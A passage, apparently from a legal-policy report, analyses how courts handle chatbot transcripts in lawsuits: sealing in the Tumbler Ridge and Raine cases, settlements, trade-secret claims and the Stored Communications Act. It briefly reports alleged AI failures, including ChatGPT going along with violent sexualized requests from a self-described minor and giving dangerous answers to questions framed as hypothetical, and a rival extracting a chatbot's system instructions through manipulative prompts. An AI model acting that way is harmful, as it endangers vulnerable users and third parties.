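She therefore found that the company had not proved its case, but left open whether the Act can cover a chatbot. Stanford CIS (2026) had argued in March that it does, and that the government needs a warrant to obtain users' prompts and the model's responses. Another company could make that argument in more detail and persuade a court that the Act applies, but it would still have to explain why it could not consent.

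### What the judge let the parties black out

Corley called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" here because the press had already made many of the conversations public. This makes sense, since a court cannot make something secret again after a magazine has printed it. But if leaks weaken the case for sealing, anyone who holds a confidential transcript and wants it opened has a reason to leak some of it. A judge who worried about this could leave the point out and reach the same result, because OpenAI's three reasons had failed regardless of the leaks. A partial leak can also be a good reason to open the full record. Unnamed sources chose the excerpts in *Mother Jones*, and readers can't tell how fairly they chose until they can see the rest.

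She allowed two categories of redactions: specific guidance on making explosives or other weapons, and references to third parties, whom the plaintiffs described as living people. She identified one such name in the complaint by the British Columbia bodies. The plaintiffs had already proposed both categories, so OpenAI's motion gained it no additional secrecy.

Corley refused the plaintiffs' request to also black out "potential minor sexual content", although both sides wanted it hidden. The plaintiffs had asked for the redaction because Van Rootselaar had told ChatGPT that she was a minor. Corley answered that the lawsuits are largely about how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor struggling with her mental health. The plaintiffs allege that it went along with requests for "violent sexualized fantasies". If the court had hidden those exchanges, the public could have read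 the allegation but not seen what ChatGPT did.

The refusal shows how much the standard depends on the claims in each case. The same passage could be sealed in a lawsuit about bad medical advice, where it would embarrass the user and prove nothing. The decision also concerned text written by a user who had died. A living teenager suing over such replies would have a much stronger argument for redaction, and a judge might accept a description of the exchange instead of its exact words.

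By all the accounts cited here, Corley ordered the release of only the part of the record that the plaintiffs had chosen to quote, which is less than some headlines suggested. She directed the plaintiffs to put their amended complaints and briefs on the public docket on December 8, with the permitted redactions. The complete logs in Exhibit 1 were to stay out of the public file for the time being. The parties had seven days from the ruling to discuss what to redact from the logs, and 14 days to file a motion covering everything either side still wanted sealed. Bot Mutiny and Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, both give this timetable, while The Canadian Press describes the 14 days as a deadline for the parties to meet about the weapons passages.

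### The Raine transcripts

A year earlier, OpenAI had itself put a user's transcripts before a California state court. Adam Raine's parents had quoted some of his chats in their complaint, and OpenAI answered in November 2025 with its "full reading" defence. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said that the complaint had used "selective portions" that needed more context, and that the court should have "the full picture". The company said it had limited the sensitive evidence it cited publicly and had submitted the transcripts under seal.

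The judge had the full transcripts, while the public had the parents' excerpts and OpenAI's description of the rest. In a December 17 update, OpenAI wrote that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed, and that the company would follow the court's decision about the public record.

OpenAI's restraint in November may well have been sincere. Its filing discussed the mental health and home life of Adam Raine, a boy who had died, and publishing all of it without asking would have deserved criticism. Secrecy also suited OpenAI, because it could cite the helpful parts while nobody outside the case could look for the unhelpful ones. These motives were largely separated once Adam's family wanted most of the chats made public. OpenAI could then no longer cite the family's feelings as a reason for secrecy, and it did not try to.

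Adam Raine's parents are the plaintiffs in his case and can weigh his privacy against their wish to have the facts known. No one in the Tumbler Ridge case is in that position. Van Rootselaar's chats are held by people she shot at or bereaved, who have no reason to protect her, and by OpenAI, which has its own reasons for secrecy. OpenAI's claim to be defending its user's privacy was therefore somewhat stronger in the Tumbler Ridge case, where it lost.

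### California's sealing rules

Neither OpenAI nor the Raines could settle the matter between themselves. Under Rule 2.550 of the California Rules of Court, the law presumes that court records are open unless a statute or other law makes them confidential. A judge may seal a record only after expressly finding facts that establish all of the following:

1. An overriding interest overcomes the public's right of access.
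2. That interest supports sealing the record.
3. There is a substantial probability that openness would prejudice the interest.
4. The proposed sealing is narrowly tailored.
5. No less restrictive means would achieve the same end.

The order must seal only the pages, or where practicable the parts of pages, that need sealing. This standard is at least as demanding as the federal one Corley applied, and requiring express findings makes it harder for a busy judge to sign the lawyers' proposed order without scrutiny.

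Under Rule 2.551, whoever wants a record sealed must file a motion with a declaration of facts that justify sealing, and the court keeps the record conditionally under seal until the judge decides. A transcript that a company submits "under seal" therefore stays secret only temporarily unless the judge grants the motion. The judge may not seal a record solely because the parties agree. If one side wants to file documents that the other side produced under a protective order, and doesn't want them sealed, it must notify the other side, which then has ten days to ask for sealing. If nobody asks, the documents go into the public file. Anyone, including a newspaper, can later ask the court to unseal a sealed record.

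The largest gap in these rules is that they do not apply to discovery motions or the records filed with them. A family asking a judge to make a company produce its safety flags may attach dozens of pages of chats to show why it needs the flags, and Rule 2.550 does not presume that those pages are open to the public. Many of the hardest-fought disputes over incident records will arise in discovery motions.

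The rules can also leave out documents attached to complaints. In *Mercury Interactive v. Klein* (2007), a California appeals court held that discovery documents attached to a complaint do not come under the rules until someone uses them at trial or submits them as a basis for a ruling on something other than discovery. If the British Columbia bodies had sued in state court and obtained the logs through discovery there, OpenAI could have argued that Exhibit 1 was not yet open to the public. The Adams estate, which is suing in state court, may face this argument. The Raines largely avoided it in their original complaint because they were quoting before OpenAI had produced anything in the lawsuit.

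### Quotations that outsiders cannot check

OpenAI has accused the plaintiffs in both cases of quoting selectively. It is probably right, since a lawyer drafting a complaint picks the worst passages and has no duty to include the rest. But OpenAI's replies were also selective, and its public evidence has mostly consisted of totals. In the Raine case it cited more than 100 referrals to help, and in its motion to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits it cited more than 1,800 refusals and more than 500 recommendations of professional help.

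These numbers don't show how many requests ChatGPT answered, or whether a refusal ended the subject. According to *Mother Jones*, Van Rootselaar learned to present her questions as hypothetical and then got answers. If that is right, ChatGPT may have gone on to answer some of the questions counted among the 1,800 refusals. The total could even help the plaintiffs, because their main complaint is that OpenAI had notice that something was wrong and did nothing, and 1,800 refusals to one user are a great deal of notice.

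OpenAI also disputes the plaintiffs' claim that updates to ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025 made violent material easier to get. It says that after a series of safety-minded replies, Van Rootselaar wrote that she disliked the new version and would use another company's AI, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. This could be strong evidence on causation, but it would be stronger if outsiders could read her remaining conversations from the months just before the attack.

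The timing did not help OpenAI's credibility. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reported that OpenAI had filed the motion weeks earlier and that a version with most of the redactions removed became public on December 7. Until the week before, the company had been asking the court to hide the quotations in the complaints. If Corley had agreed, the public record would have contained the accusations without the evidence, and OpenAI could have kept calling the quotations misleading without anyone outside the case knowing what they were.

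Selective quotation does much less damage in court than outside it, because the lawyers on both sides have the logs and can correct each other. If one party introduces part of a statement at trial, Federal Rule of Evidence 106 lets the other require that the jury also hear any other part that in fairness should be considered at the same time. Newspaper readers and legislators have no such protection. Legislators were drafting letters about the Criminal Code based on a magazine's excerpts.

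Corley could use Exhibit 1 to fix much of this. OpenAI drew its totals from the logs as a whole, so it would struggle to argue that the logs as a whole have little to do with the merits. The weapons passages are harder, because they may matter most to the claim that ChatGPT helped the shooter, and she has allowed the parties to redact them. One answer would be to label each redaction with the passage's general subject and whether ChatGPT answered or refused. Readers could then check OpenAI's counts, at least roughly, without learning how to build a weapon.

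Someone has to ask the court for public access, and in the Tumbler Ridge cases the plaintiffs did. Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, also moved to intervene and unseal the records, and Corley denied its motion as moot. A publisher's motion would matter far more in a case where the company and the family both preferred secrecy. California's rule against sealing by agreement helps somewhat in such a case, but a judge who hears only the argument for sealing will often accept it.

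### Settling before there is anything to unseal

Sealing rules cover only what the parties file, and most American civil lawsuits end without a trial, often in a settlement. If a company settles before anyone files an important motion, the complete transcript may never reach the court. The plaintiff's lawyers may also have to give up their copy. The model protective order used in Corley's district requires each side to return or destroy the other's confidential material within 60 days of the end of the case, though lawyers may keep an archive of court filings and their own work. The company could then have the only complete copy and no further duty to preserve it for that lawsuit.

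Some of the Tumbler Ridge claims might have ended this way. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that witnesses to the shooting filed 30 new lawsuits in September and that Eby blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation. He called its departure inexcusable, and it may have left the witnesses facing years of litigation instead of receiving a settlement payment. California law makes what the parties say in mediation confidential. A successful mediation with all the plaintiffs could have kept the public from ever learning what the logs contain, and OpenAI would have avoided the December ruling.

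A family that accepts such an offer has done nothing wrong. It may need the money or dread seeing a child's messages in the news. Its lawyer owes a duty to the client, not to other users of the product. But the offers are unlikely to be random. A company has the most to gain by settling early when the transcript is damning, and it has every reason to keep litigating and file a transcript that clears it. The transcripts that reach the public could therefore make chatbots look safer than they are. Companies also settle weak claims to save legal fees, which may partly offset this bias.

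A settlement can't easily make private again what a complaint has already made public. The Raines' lawyers quoted Adam's chats at the start of the case, and a later agreement would not have removed those quotations from the newspapers. Families who have their own copy of the conversation can therefore make some of it public before a company offers to settle. They can't do this with the classifier scores, staff notes and system instructions, which only the company has, so those are the parts of the incident record that an early settlement most reliably hides.

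When the injured person is a child who survived, a judge usually has to approve the settlement, which creates at least one more court filing. But the judge is deciding whether the terms are fair to the child, and the lawyers can generally address that without attaching any of the chats.

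## Are transcripts trade secrets?

One person's conversation with a chatbot is almost certainly not a trade secret, because the company has already shown it to the user. Some other parts of the incident record are more likely to qualify, as is a collection of millions of conversations.

At least one company has reportedly claimed that a single user's chats are trade secrets. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. She told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company was calling the messages he wrote in his last minutes "confidential trade secrets", according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) of the hearing. Her lawyers had read the messages and referred to them in court filings, but she said she had not been able to see them. A company spokesperson replied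 that nobody had ever denied Garcia access to her son's chat logs, according to Ars Technica's *After child's trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration*.

Both accounts could be partly true. If the company produced the chats under a protective order and marked them confidential, Garcia's lawyers could read them at once, while Garcia might have needed permission from the company or a judge. The marking doesn't mean that a judge has found a trade secret, because a company's own lawyers usually apply it, and it stands until somebody challenges it.

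### The test, part by part

American states and the federal government define trade secrets in much the same way. Florida's definition, which the Florida Senate quotes in its review, covers almost any kind of information, including a "compilation", that meets two conditions. The information must have economic value because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily learn it by proper means. The owner must also make reasonable efforts to keep it secret.

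The first condition excludes information whose disclosure would hurt only a company's reputation. If a newspaper printed a transcript in which a chatbot encourages a suicide, it could cost the company a lot of money, but only because customers and jurors would think worse of the product. A rival couldn't use the transcript to build anything. Rivals do profit from each other's scandals, so a lawyer could argue that the definition covers such transcripts, but then every hidden defect would be a trade secret. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar idea in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data. In a footnote, the Court explained that if disclosure reveals a product's harmful side effects and sales fall, the company has not lost a trade secret, because it has not lost an advantage over its competitors.

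Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that companies can more easily claim secrecy for detailed "nuts and bolts" information, like a recipe, than for general descriptions, which give rivals less to copy.

| Part of the record | Could a rival profit from it? | Has the company kept it secret? | Is it a trade secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reply the user has already read | Hardly; a rival can open an account and ask the same thing | No | Almost certainly not |
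| System instructions | Yes, if they took work to write and make the replies better | Often, though some companies publish them | Possibly, for the unpublished parts |
| Classifier thresholds: the scores at which a filter blocks a reply or alerts staff | A little; a cut-off score is of limited use without the classifier | Usually | Arguable |
| Internal reviews of the incident | Perhaps, from passages on which fixes worked | Usually | Some passages |
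| A large collection of logs | Yes | Mostly, though each user has seen a small part | Plausibly, as a compilation |

System instructions probably have the strongest claim to trade secret protection of anything in a single incident record. In a 2025 court complaint in Massachusetts, OpenEvidence, which runs a chatbot for doctors, accused a rival called Pathway Medical of stealing its instructions by typing manipulative questions into the chatbot. Such a dispute depends partly on whether tricking a chatbot is a "proper means" of finding something out. But the instruction that matters to a bereaved family may be of no use to a rival. The Adams estate, for example, alleges an instruction not to challenge false premises. If it exists, it is a single design choice that a competitor could easily think of, and a judge could release it while leaving the rest of the instructions blacked out.

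A classifier's threshold is different from the score it gives a conversation. A rival would learn almost nothing from one conversation's score. A family needs both numbers to tell whether the filter should have reacted. OpenAI hasn't treated all classifier results as too sensitive to give its opponents. In December 2025, it told the New York court that the newspapers and the authors had both requested and received classifier data about ChatGPT's behaviour.

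Internal reviews vary the most in whether their contents qualify as trade secrets. American trade-secret law can protect negative knowledge, such as expensive research showing that a method doesn't work. An engineer's account of three failed fixes might therefore qualify, but an email in which a manager decides not to call the police would not. To keep the whole review from a plaintiff, a company will more likely say that its lawyers commissioned it and invoke the protections for legal advice and for work done in preparation for a lawsuit, which are harder to overcome than trade secrecy.

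### Does the argument from bulk data work?

The strongest argument for the company starts from the whole collection of logs and then extends to each transcript in it. It goes roughly like this:

1. Logs in bulk reveal how a model behaves in situations that no outsider could reproduce.
2. They reveal how its safety systems work and where they fail.
3. They reveal what customers use the product for.
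4. Rivals could use all this to improve their own products without paying for it.
5. Attackers could use it to get around the safeguards.
6. Every transcript is a piece of that collection, so courts should protect each one.

The claim about model behaviour is weak for a single transcript, because a rival can ask ChatGPT the same question. If the company has withdrawn the model, the transcript may be the only remaining evidence of how it behaved, but a rival has little use for that information about an obsolete model. The claim is much stronger for millions of conversations. A rival could use them to see how often the model refuses, flatters users or makes mistakes across every subject people raise, and would need a very large testing programme to learn this from outside.

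Safety methods follow a similar pattern. A single transcript shows what one safeguard did on one occasion, which isn't enough to work out its threshold. Millions of transcripts would let someone estimate that threshold by comparing the requests that succeeded with those that failed. But even a single transcript may contain a wording that got a dangerous answer.

It takes a large collection of transcripts, not just one, to show how customers generally use a product, and the companies already publish some of this information. OpenAI's brief cites its own study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, for which the company removed the identifiers from 1 million messages and let no one on the research team read them. Guarding the messages helps OpenAI show reasonable efforts to keep them secret, but it can hardly claim the broad pattern of use as a trade secret after publishing it.

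Bulk logs are most valuable for copying a model. Developers can train one model on another's replies, which is called distillation, and 20 million conversations would be useful material. A rival with enough accounts can generate replies itself, but it can't easily generate the other half of the logs, the questions that millions of real people chose to ask. So a good part of the commercial value lies in words that the company didn't write. OpenAI told the court that the private information in the logs is "owned predominantly, if not entirely, by non-party ChatGPT users". It said this to protect users, but it would be awkward for a company to say this in one case and claim the same text as its own trade secret in another.

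Attackers pose a real danger, but that mostly isn't a reason to treat transcripts as trade secrets. The legal test concerns economic value, and someone seeking weapon instructions is not a competitor. A judge can redact a passage because it is dangerous, as Corley did in the Tumbler Ridge cases, without deciding whether anyone owns it.

Even if a court accepted that OpenAI's bulk collection of conversations is a trade secret, it would not follow that one user's chats are. A customer list is a standard example of a trade secret, yet no customer's name is secret by itself, and a shop that reveals one name in a lawsuit still has a valuable list. Similarly, OpenAI could disclose one user's chats and keep nearly all the value of its tens of billions of conversations.

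A public archive of several thousand incident transcripts would be a harder case. Every transcript would show the product failing, so the archive would be much more informative than a random sample of the same size. Rivals would learn which failures to avoid without having to go through them first. The company could fairly object that this helps its competitors, but helping others avoid the same failures is also the main purpose of a safety archive.

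### The companies have mostly argued privacy

AI companies resisting demands for conversation logs have relied on privacy far more than on trade secrecy. In its December 2025 brief, OpenAI never claims that the 20 million logs contain its own trade secrets. It uses "proprietary" for material such as a user's trading strategy. OpenAI gave Corley three reasons for sealing the Tumbler Ridge chats, and trade secrecy was not one of them. If Anthropic volunteered its sample to the music publishers, as OpenAI says, that is hard to reconcile with the idea that such logs are too valuable for an opponent to see.

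Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies are turning to trade-secret law against competitors and former employees, partly because other kinds of intellectual property protect AI technology poorly. So they presumably know how to make a trade-secret argument, and have chosen not to make it their main one when users' chats are at issue.

A company has fairly obvious reasons for that choice. To claim a trade secret, it has to identify the secret and give evidence of its value. It also has to tell a court that its users' conversations are a business asset, which is likely to offend parents like Garcia, who told the senators that no parent should hear that a child's "final thoughts and words belong to any corporation". Even if the company wins the argument, it may gain very little, because the usual remedy for a trade secret in discovery is a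 protective order, which still lets the plaintiff's lawyers see the document.

### A trade secret can still be evidence

Under section 90.506 of Florida's Evidence Code, for example, the owner of a trade secret has a privilege to refuse to disclose it and to stop others from disclosing it, as long as the privilege doesn't conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. This privilege is much weaker than the one for conversations with a lawyer. According to the Florida Senate's review, courts can generally order production if the need for the information outweighs the interest in confidentiality. A judge who orders production must take the protective measures that the interests of the owner, the parties and justice require.

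Suppose a Florida family asks for the threshold at which a company's self-harm filter alerts its staff, and the company invokes the trade secret privilege. The judge would probably inspect the document in private first to see whether it contains a trade secret. If it does, the family has to explain why it needs the threshold. It has a good explanation, because without the threshold nobody can tell whether the filter missed the conversation or the filter caught it and the staff did nothing, which are different kinds of negligence. The judge could then let the family's lawyers and an independent expert see the threshold, exclude anyone who works for a competitor, and require everyone to return or destroy their copies afterwards.

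The same family would have a much weaker case for obtaining the classifier's full design, or its thresholds for fraud and copyright. Balancing need against secrecy therefore tends to narrow a request rather than defeat it. The company's claim over the transcript itself would probably fail before any balancing, because the transcript contains no trade secret.

A court can also keep a document that a plaintiff obtains this way out of the public file. Trade secrets are a recognised reason for sealing, even under the higher federal standard, but the company would have to show which passages contain them.

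### When the state forces publication

Laws that make a company publish its trade secrets raise a problem under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. *Monsanto* established that a trade secret can count as property, and publishing the secret destroys the owner's property in it. Discovery under a protective order largely avoids this problem because the information stays confidential when only a few lawyers can read it.

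Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health, safety and environmental data so that it could sell its pesticides. In 1978 Congress changed the law to let the agency publish much of that data and use it in judging rivals' applications. The Supreme Court's answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted each piece:

- **Before 1972**, the statute had promised no confidentiality, so disclosure took nothing from the company.
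- **Between 1972 and 1978**, the statute had expressly promised to protect data that a company marked as a trade secret. Monsanto had reasonably relied on the promise, so publishing that data could be a taking.
- **After the 1978 change**, Monsanto knew that the agency could publish and submitted its data anyway, in return for permission to sell. That was not a taking.

Even for the middle period, the Court would not block publication. Monsanto's remedy was to ask for money.

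xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which the maker of the Grok chatbot filed in a Supreme Court case about drug prices, reads *Monsanto* as close to a flat rule that forced disclosure of a trade secret is a taking. xAI argues that a trade secret is valuable only because it is secret, so disclosure destroys the property completely. The brief also cites *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court sided with tobacco companies that objected to revealing their ingredients, although few industries had drawn more scrutiny from regulators. xAI also thinks the First Amendment allows a company to keep quiet about what its "internal analysis shows about a product's efficacy and its flaws", a description that would fit an internal review of a death.

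The rule that disclosing a trade secret is automatically a taking is hard to find in *Monsanto*. The data the company submitted after 1978 could lose its secrecy as completely as the rest, yet the Court found no taking of that data. Hattingh knows of nobody who has won a trade-secret case on that theory. Courts more often weigh the economic damage, why the government acted, and whether the owner could reasonably have expected secrecy when it invested in the information.

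On that approach, a law requiring companies to publish incident transcripts looks fairly safe. The user has already read the replies, so there is usually no secret to take. Under the *Monsanto* footnote, sales lost because a transcript is shocking would not count. If the law applies only to future products, companies will know the terms before they sell anything. Timing is the weak point of retroactive laws, as LawAI, a legal research institute, notes about a California statute that covers models released before its enactment. A state that demanded unpublished system instructions and internal reviews from 2024 would have a harder time than one that announced the rule in advance.

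That California statute, AB 2013, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. It has led to the main test so far of an AI company's trade-secret claim against a disclosure law. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's description of its own too "abstract", according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator*. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". The law firm Jones Walker observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted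 their summaries without suing, which probably weakened xAI's case.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. By November 28 it had not published a decision, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. xAI now argues that competitors could work out which data to gather from even an incomplete description of where its own came from. This resembles the bulk-data argument, since it asks a court to protect a small disclosure because of what it might reveal about something larger. It is more plausible for training data, where the name of one unusual source could be worth copying, than for a conversation.

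The drug-price case could matter more in the long run. Oregon requires drug companies to report how they set certain prices, and lets the state publish trade secrets from those reports only if publication is in the public interest. The Ninth Circuit upheld the law, two to one, in August 2025. The industry's trade association, PhRMA (2026), has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can ever reasonably expect to keep trade secrets from disclosure. In June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*).

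A ruling for the drug companies would make it harder for states to argue that any regulated business should have expected disclosure requirements. California has already made a version of that argument against xAI. It is somewhat weak there, because xAI was founded in 2023, when the AI industry had few rules of its own. The argument gets stronger each year as states pass more AI laws.

Some of those laws, however, expressly exempt trade secrets. Hattingh points to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. Such an exemption looks much like the promise Congress made to pesticide companies in 1972. If a state later repealed it and published the reports collected while the exemption was in force, a developer could argue that it was in the same position as Monsanto between 1972 and 1978, and seek compensation.

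## Whose privacy is at stake?

AI companies cite privacy more than any other reason for withholding conversation logs, but the privacy at stake is that of users and the people they mention. One transcript can involve a dead user, the mother he complained about and a neighbour who doesn't know she is named in it, and their wishes may conflict. A company can fairly raise their interests with a judge, but its argument is much weaker once the person concerned, or that person's estate, asks for the record.

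### The people in the record

| Person | Who can assert the interest | Who can waive it | Can the company assert it for them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living user | The user | The user | Yes, until the user asks for disclosure |
| Dead user | The executor or administrator; close relatives, for their own privacy | The executor or administrator, within limits that vary by state | Yes, but weakly if the estate disagrees |
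| Minor | A parent, a guardian or someone the court appoints | The same people, sometimes with a judge's approval | Yes, though the child may not be bound by its terms of use |
| Person named in the chat | That person, if they ever find out | Only that person | Yes, and so can the lawyers on either side |
| Unrelated user in a sample | That user, in theory | Only that user | Yes, and often nobody else will |

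A living user who sues over a conversation can hardly cite privacy to keep it from the other side. The privacy question is harder when a surviving user has hurt someone else and the victim sues the company. The user isn't a party to that suit, may be facing criminal charges, and has good reason to object to disclosure.

Death weakens a privacy claim in American law but doesn't quite end it. Relatives generally can't sue for an invasion of a dead person's privacy, but they have a privacy interest of their own, which the U.S. Supreme Court recognised in *National Archives v. Favish* (2004) when it kept death-scene photographs of a White House lawyer from the public. An estate can sometimes waive the dead person's interest. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo* (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a dead man's personal representatives could consent on his behalf to the release of his emails.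 Most states have a uniform law on digital assets that gives an executor the contents of messages only if the user agreed or a court directs it. Few teenagers leave instructions about their chat history, so their parents will usually need a court order.

Parents also speak for living children, which is a problem when a teenager has told a chatbot something to keep it from them. A child's agreement may have little legal force. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026), a proposed class action was filed in October 2026 on behalf of two Hawaii children, aged 12 and 16. The suit alleges that ChatGPT's terms of use are void for minors under California law and that OpenAI never obtained the parents' effective consent. If a court accepts these allegations, OpenAI could not use those terms as proof that a child had agreed to disclosure.

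People mentioned in someone else's chat never accepted any terms of service. Redaction protects their privacy fairly well, since a lawyer can follow a conversation about "my sister" without knowing her name.

The unrelated users in a bulk sample have the least say. Ars Technica's *Judge denies creating "mass surveillance program" harming all ChatGPT users* reports that two users asked to intervene in the copyright litigation when Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats, and she refused both. One of them, Hunt, said he had learned only by chance, from an online forum, that OpenAI was keeping his chats, and he called the order a "mass surveillance program". Her refusals left OpenAI as the obvious party to speak for the users.

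It isn't a dependable one, though. In August 2026 OpenAI asked a federal judge in San Diego to dismiss a lawsuit by a user who says the company disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. It argued that she had consented to terms that "expressly inform users" that their prompts may go to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). A person can agree to one disclosure and object to another, so the two positions don't strictly contradict each other. But a company that stresses its users' privacy when asked for evidence, and their consent when they sue it, is following its own interests both times.

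### How the Stored Communications Act works

Judges resolve most privacy arguments by weighing one interest against another, but the Stored Communications Act, where it applies, forbids disclosure no matter how badly the other side needs the messages.

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, when email was new. The Act covers electronic communication services, which let users send or receive messages, and remote computing services, which offer the public computer storage or processing. One company can be both. In *Crispin v. Christian Audigier* (2010), a federal court in California treated Facebook and MySpace as electronic communication services for messages the recipient had not opened and as remote computing services for messages the recipient had opened. It held that neither company could disclose private messages in response to a civil subpoena.

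The Stored Communications Act lets police obtain messages with a warrant but has no matching exception for civil lawsuits, as Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) explains. This can protect a company even when it is the defendant. In *Viacom v. YouTube* (2008), a copyright case, a New York federal court refused to make YouTube hand over videos that its users had marked private.

There are several ways around the bar:

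- **Consent.** The sender, the addressee or the intended recipient can agree to disclosure. For a remote computing service, the subscriber can too.
- **Emergencies.** A provider may tell an American government agency about a message if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.
- **Records that aren't contents.** A provider may give a private litigant account details and the times of messages.

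The Act's definition of contents also matters for the rest of the incident record. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) quotes that definition, which covers information about a message's "substance, purport, or meaning". A login time clearly falls outside the definition, but a safety flag that labels a conversation as violent arguably meets it, so a company could try to use the Act to withhold the flag along with the chat. Someone would have to go through a staff note about whether to call the police line by line to separate what reveals the chat's contents from what doesn't.

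Consent permits a provider to disclose messages but does not require it to. A litigant who wants to compel disclosure can go through the user instead. *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008) was a suit on behalf of a murdered woman's son, who wanted city officials' text messages from a pager company. The court held that the city controlled the messages, because it had a contract with the company and could ask for them, and ordered the city to authorise their release. In *Al Noaimi v. Zaid* (2012), a Kansas federal court similarly made a litigant consent to the release of stored emails. Colorado Lawyer therefore advises lawyers to request chats from the opposing party rather than from the AI company.

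That advice works well when the user is a party. A user who is suing can consent, and so can a dead user's estate if state law gives it the power. The advice is much less help to a stranger whom the user injured. If the user is dead and the estate won't cooperate, the Act could keep the victim's family from getting the transcripts at all, unless the AI company counts as the recipient of the messages and can consent on its own.

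### Is a chatbot a covered service?

No American court had directly decided this question when Colorado Lawyer's article appeared in the spring of 2026, and Judge Corley left it open in December.

Pfefferkorn, who works on surveillance law at Stanford, thinks the Act plainly covers conversations with AI. She points out that courts have treated data passing between a browser and a website as an electronic communication for more than 20 years, even though there is only a computer at the other end. They have also counted search queries and entries in online forms as contents. A prompt is much like a search query, and a reply carries the substance of the exchange as directly as the prompt does. She also cites surveillance specialists Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who argue from the Act's legislative history that a communication doesn't need a human recipient.

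Federal agents seem to agree. Homeland Security investigators cited the Act in their application for a warrant, which they obtained, for one ChatGPT user's data, though Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have copied the wording from a template for email warrants. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a panel where lawyers also thought the Act probably covered many chatbots as both kinds of service.

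Colorado Lawyer leans toward the same view but relies partly on *Frank v. Gaos*, a settled lawsuit over Google's sharing of search queries. The settlement is poor evidence of what the law is, since Google may have settled for many reasons.

The best argument on the other side is that a chatbot company answers the user's message rather than carrying it to someone else. Courts have drawn this distinction for ordinary businesses. In a 2005 case about passenger data, a New York federal court held that JetBlue was not a covered provider merely because customers booked flights on its website. Pfefferkorn's website cases show that a prompt is a communication, but they don't establish that the company receiving it is a communication *service*. A chatbot is more like a messaging app than an airline is, since conversation is the whole product, but the only participants are the user and the company's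 software.

A remote computing service doesn't need a second person, so that category seems to fit a company that stores chat histories better. But the Act protects contents held by such a service only if the provider holds them solely to provide storage or processing and isn't authorised to look at them for other purposes. Social media companies have been disputing that condition in court in California. Adrian Pina, who was charged with murdering his brother Samuel, subpoenaed Snap and Meta for two years of Samuel's posts and messages, hoping they would show that Samuel had a violent character, according to Justia's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*. In a 2024 opinion on the California Courts website, a state appeals court held that the companies' "ability to access and use their customers' information" put them outside the Act.

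The same reasoning would apply to any AI company that trains its models on customers' chats. It might not apply to a chatbot that the same company sells to businesses with a promise not to use their data. The law's protection would then depend on a setting that most people have never opened.

California's Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, so it isn't settled law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, urged the justices to overrule it, arguing that people reasonably expect a provider not to pass on their messages even though the provider can read them. An article in Lawfare that criticised the ruling noted that Congress had deliberately defined the covered services broadly so that the statute would last.

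Plaintiffs' lawyers have a practical reason to hope that EFF is right, because the Act also stops providers from volunteering people's messages to the police, an employer or anyone who will pay. If a bereaved family persuaded a court that the Act doesn't cover ChatGPT, the family would get one transcript, but every other user would lose a protection they might need. Consent would give the family the same transcript and leave that protection in place.

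OpenAI has relied on the Act somewhat inconsistently. Its December 2025 brief against handing over the 20 million logs cites court decisions, procedural rules and a law review article, but not the Act. If the Act covers ChatGPT, invoking it would have been a far stronger argument than asking the judge to give the users' privacy more weight.

### What removing names leaves behind

When neither consent nor the statute settles the matter, courts tend to rely on de-identification. The process OpenAI described to the New York court removes names, contact information and numeric identifiers, but leaves private details that don't directly identify the person who typed them.

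Whether someone could still identify that person is an old question. The law professor Paul Ohm argued in *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010), which OpenAI's brief cites, that "data can be either useful or perfectly anonymous but never both". One of his main examples was AOL's 2006 release of search queries. AOL had replaced the names of about 650,000 users with numbers, but people search for their own towns, relatives and illnesses. Two reporters used such searches to identify one user, and OpenAI pointed out that they worked for the *New York Times*.

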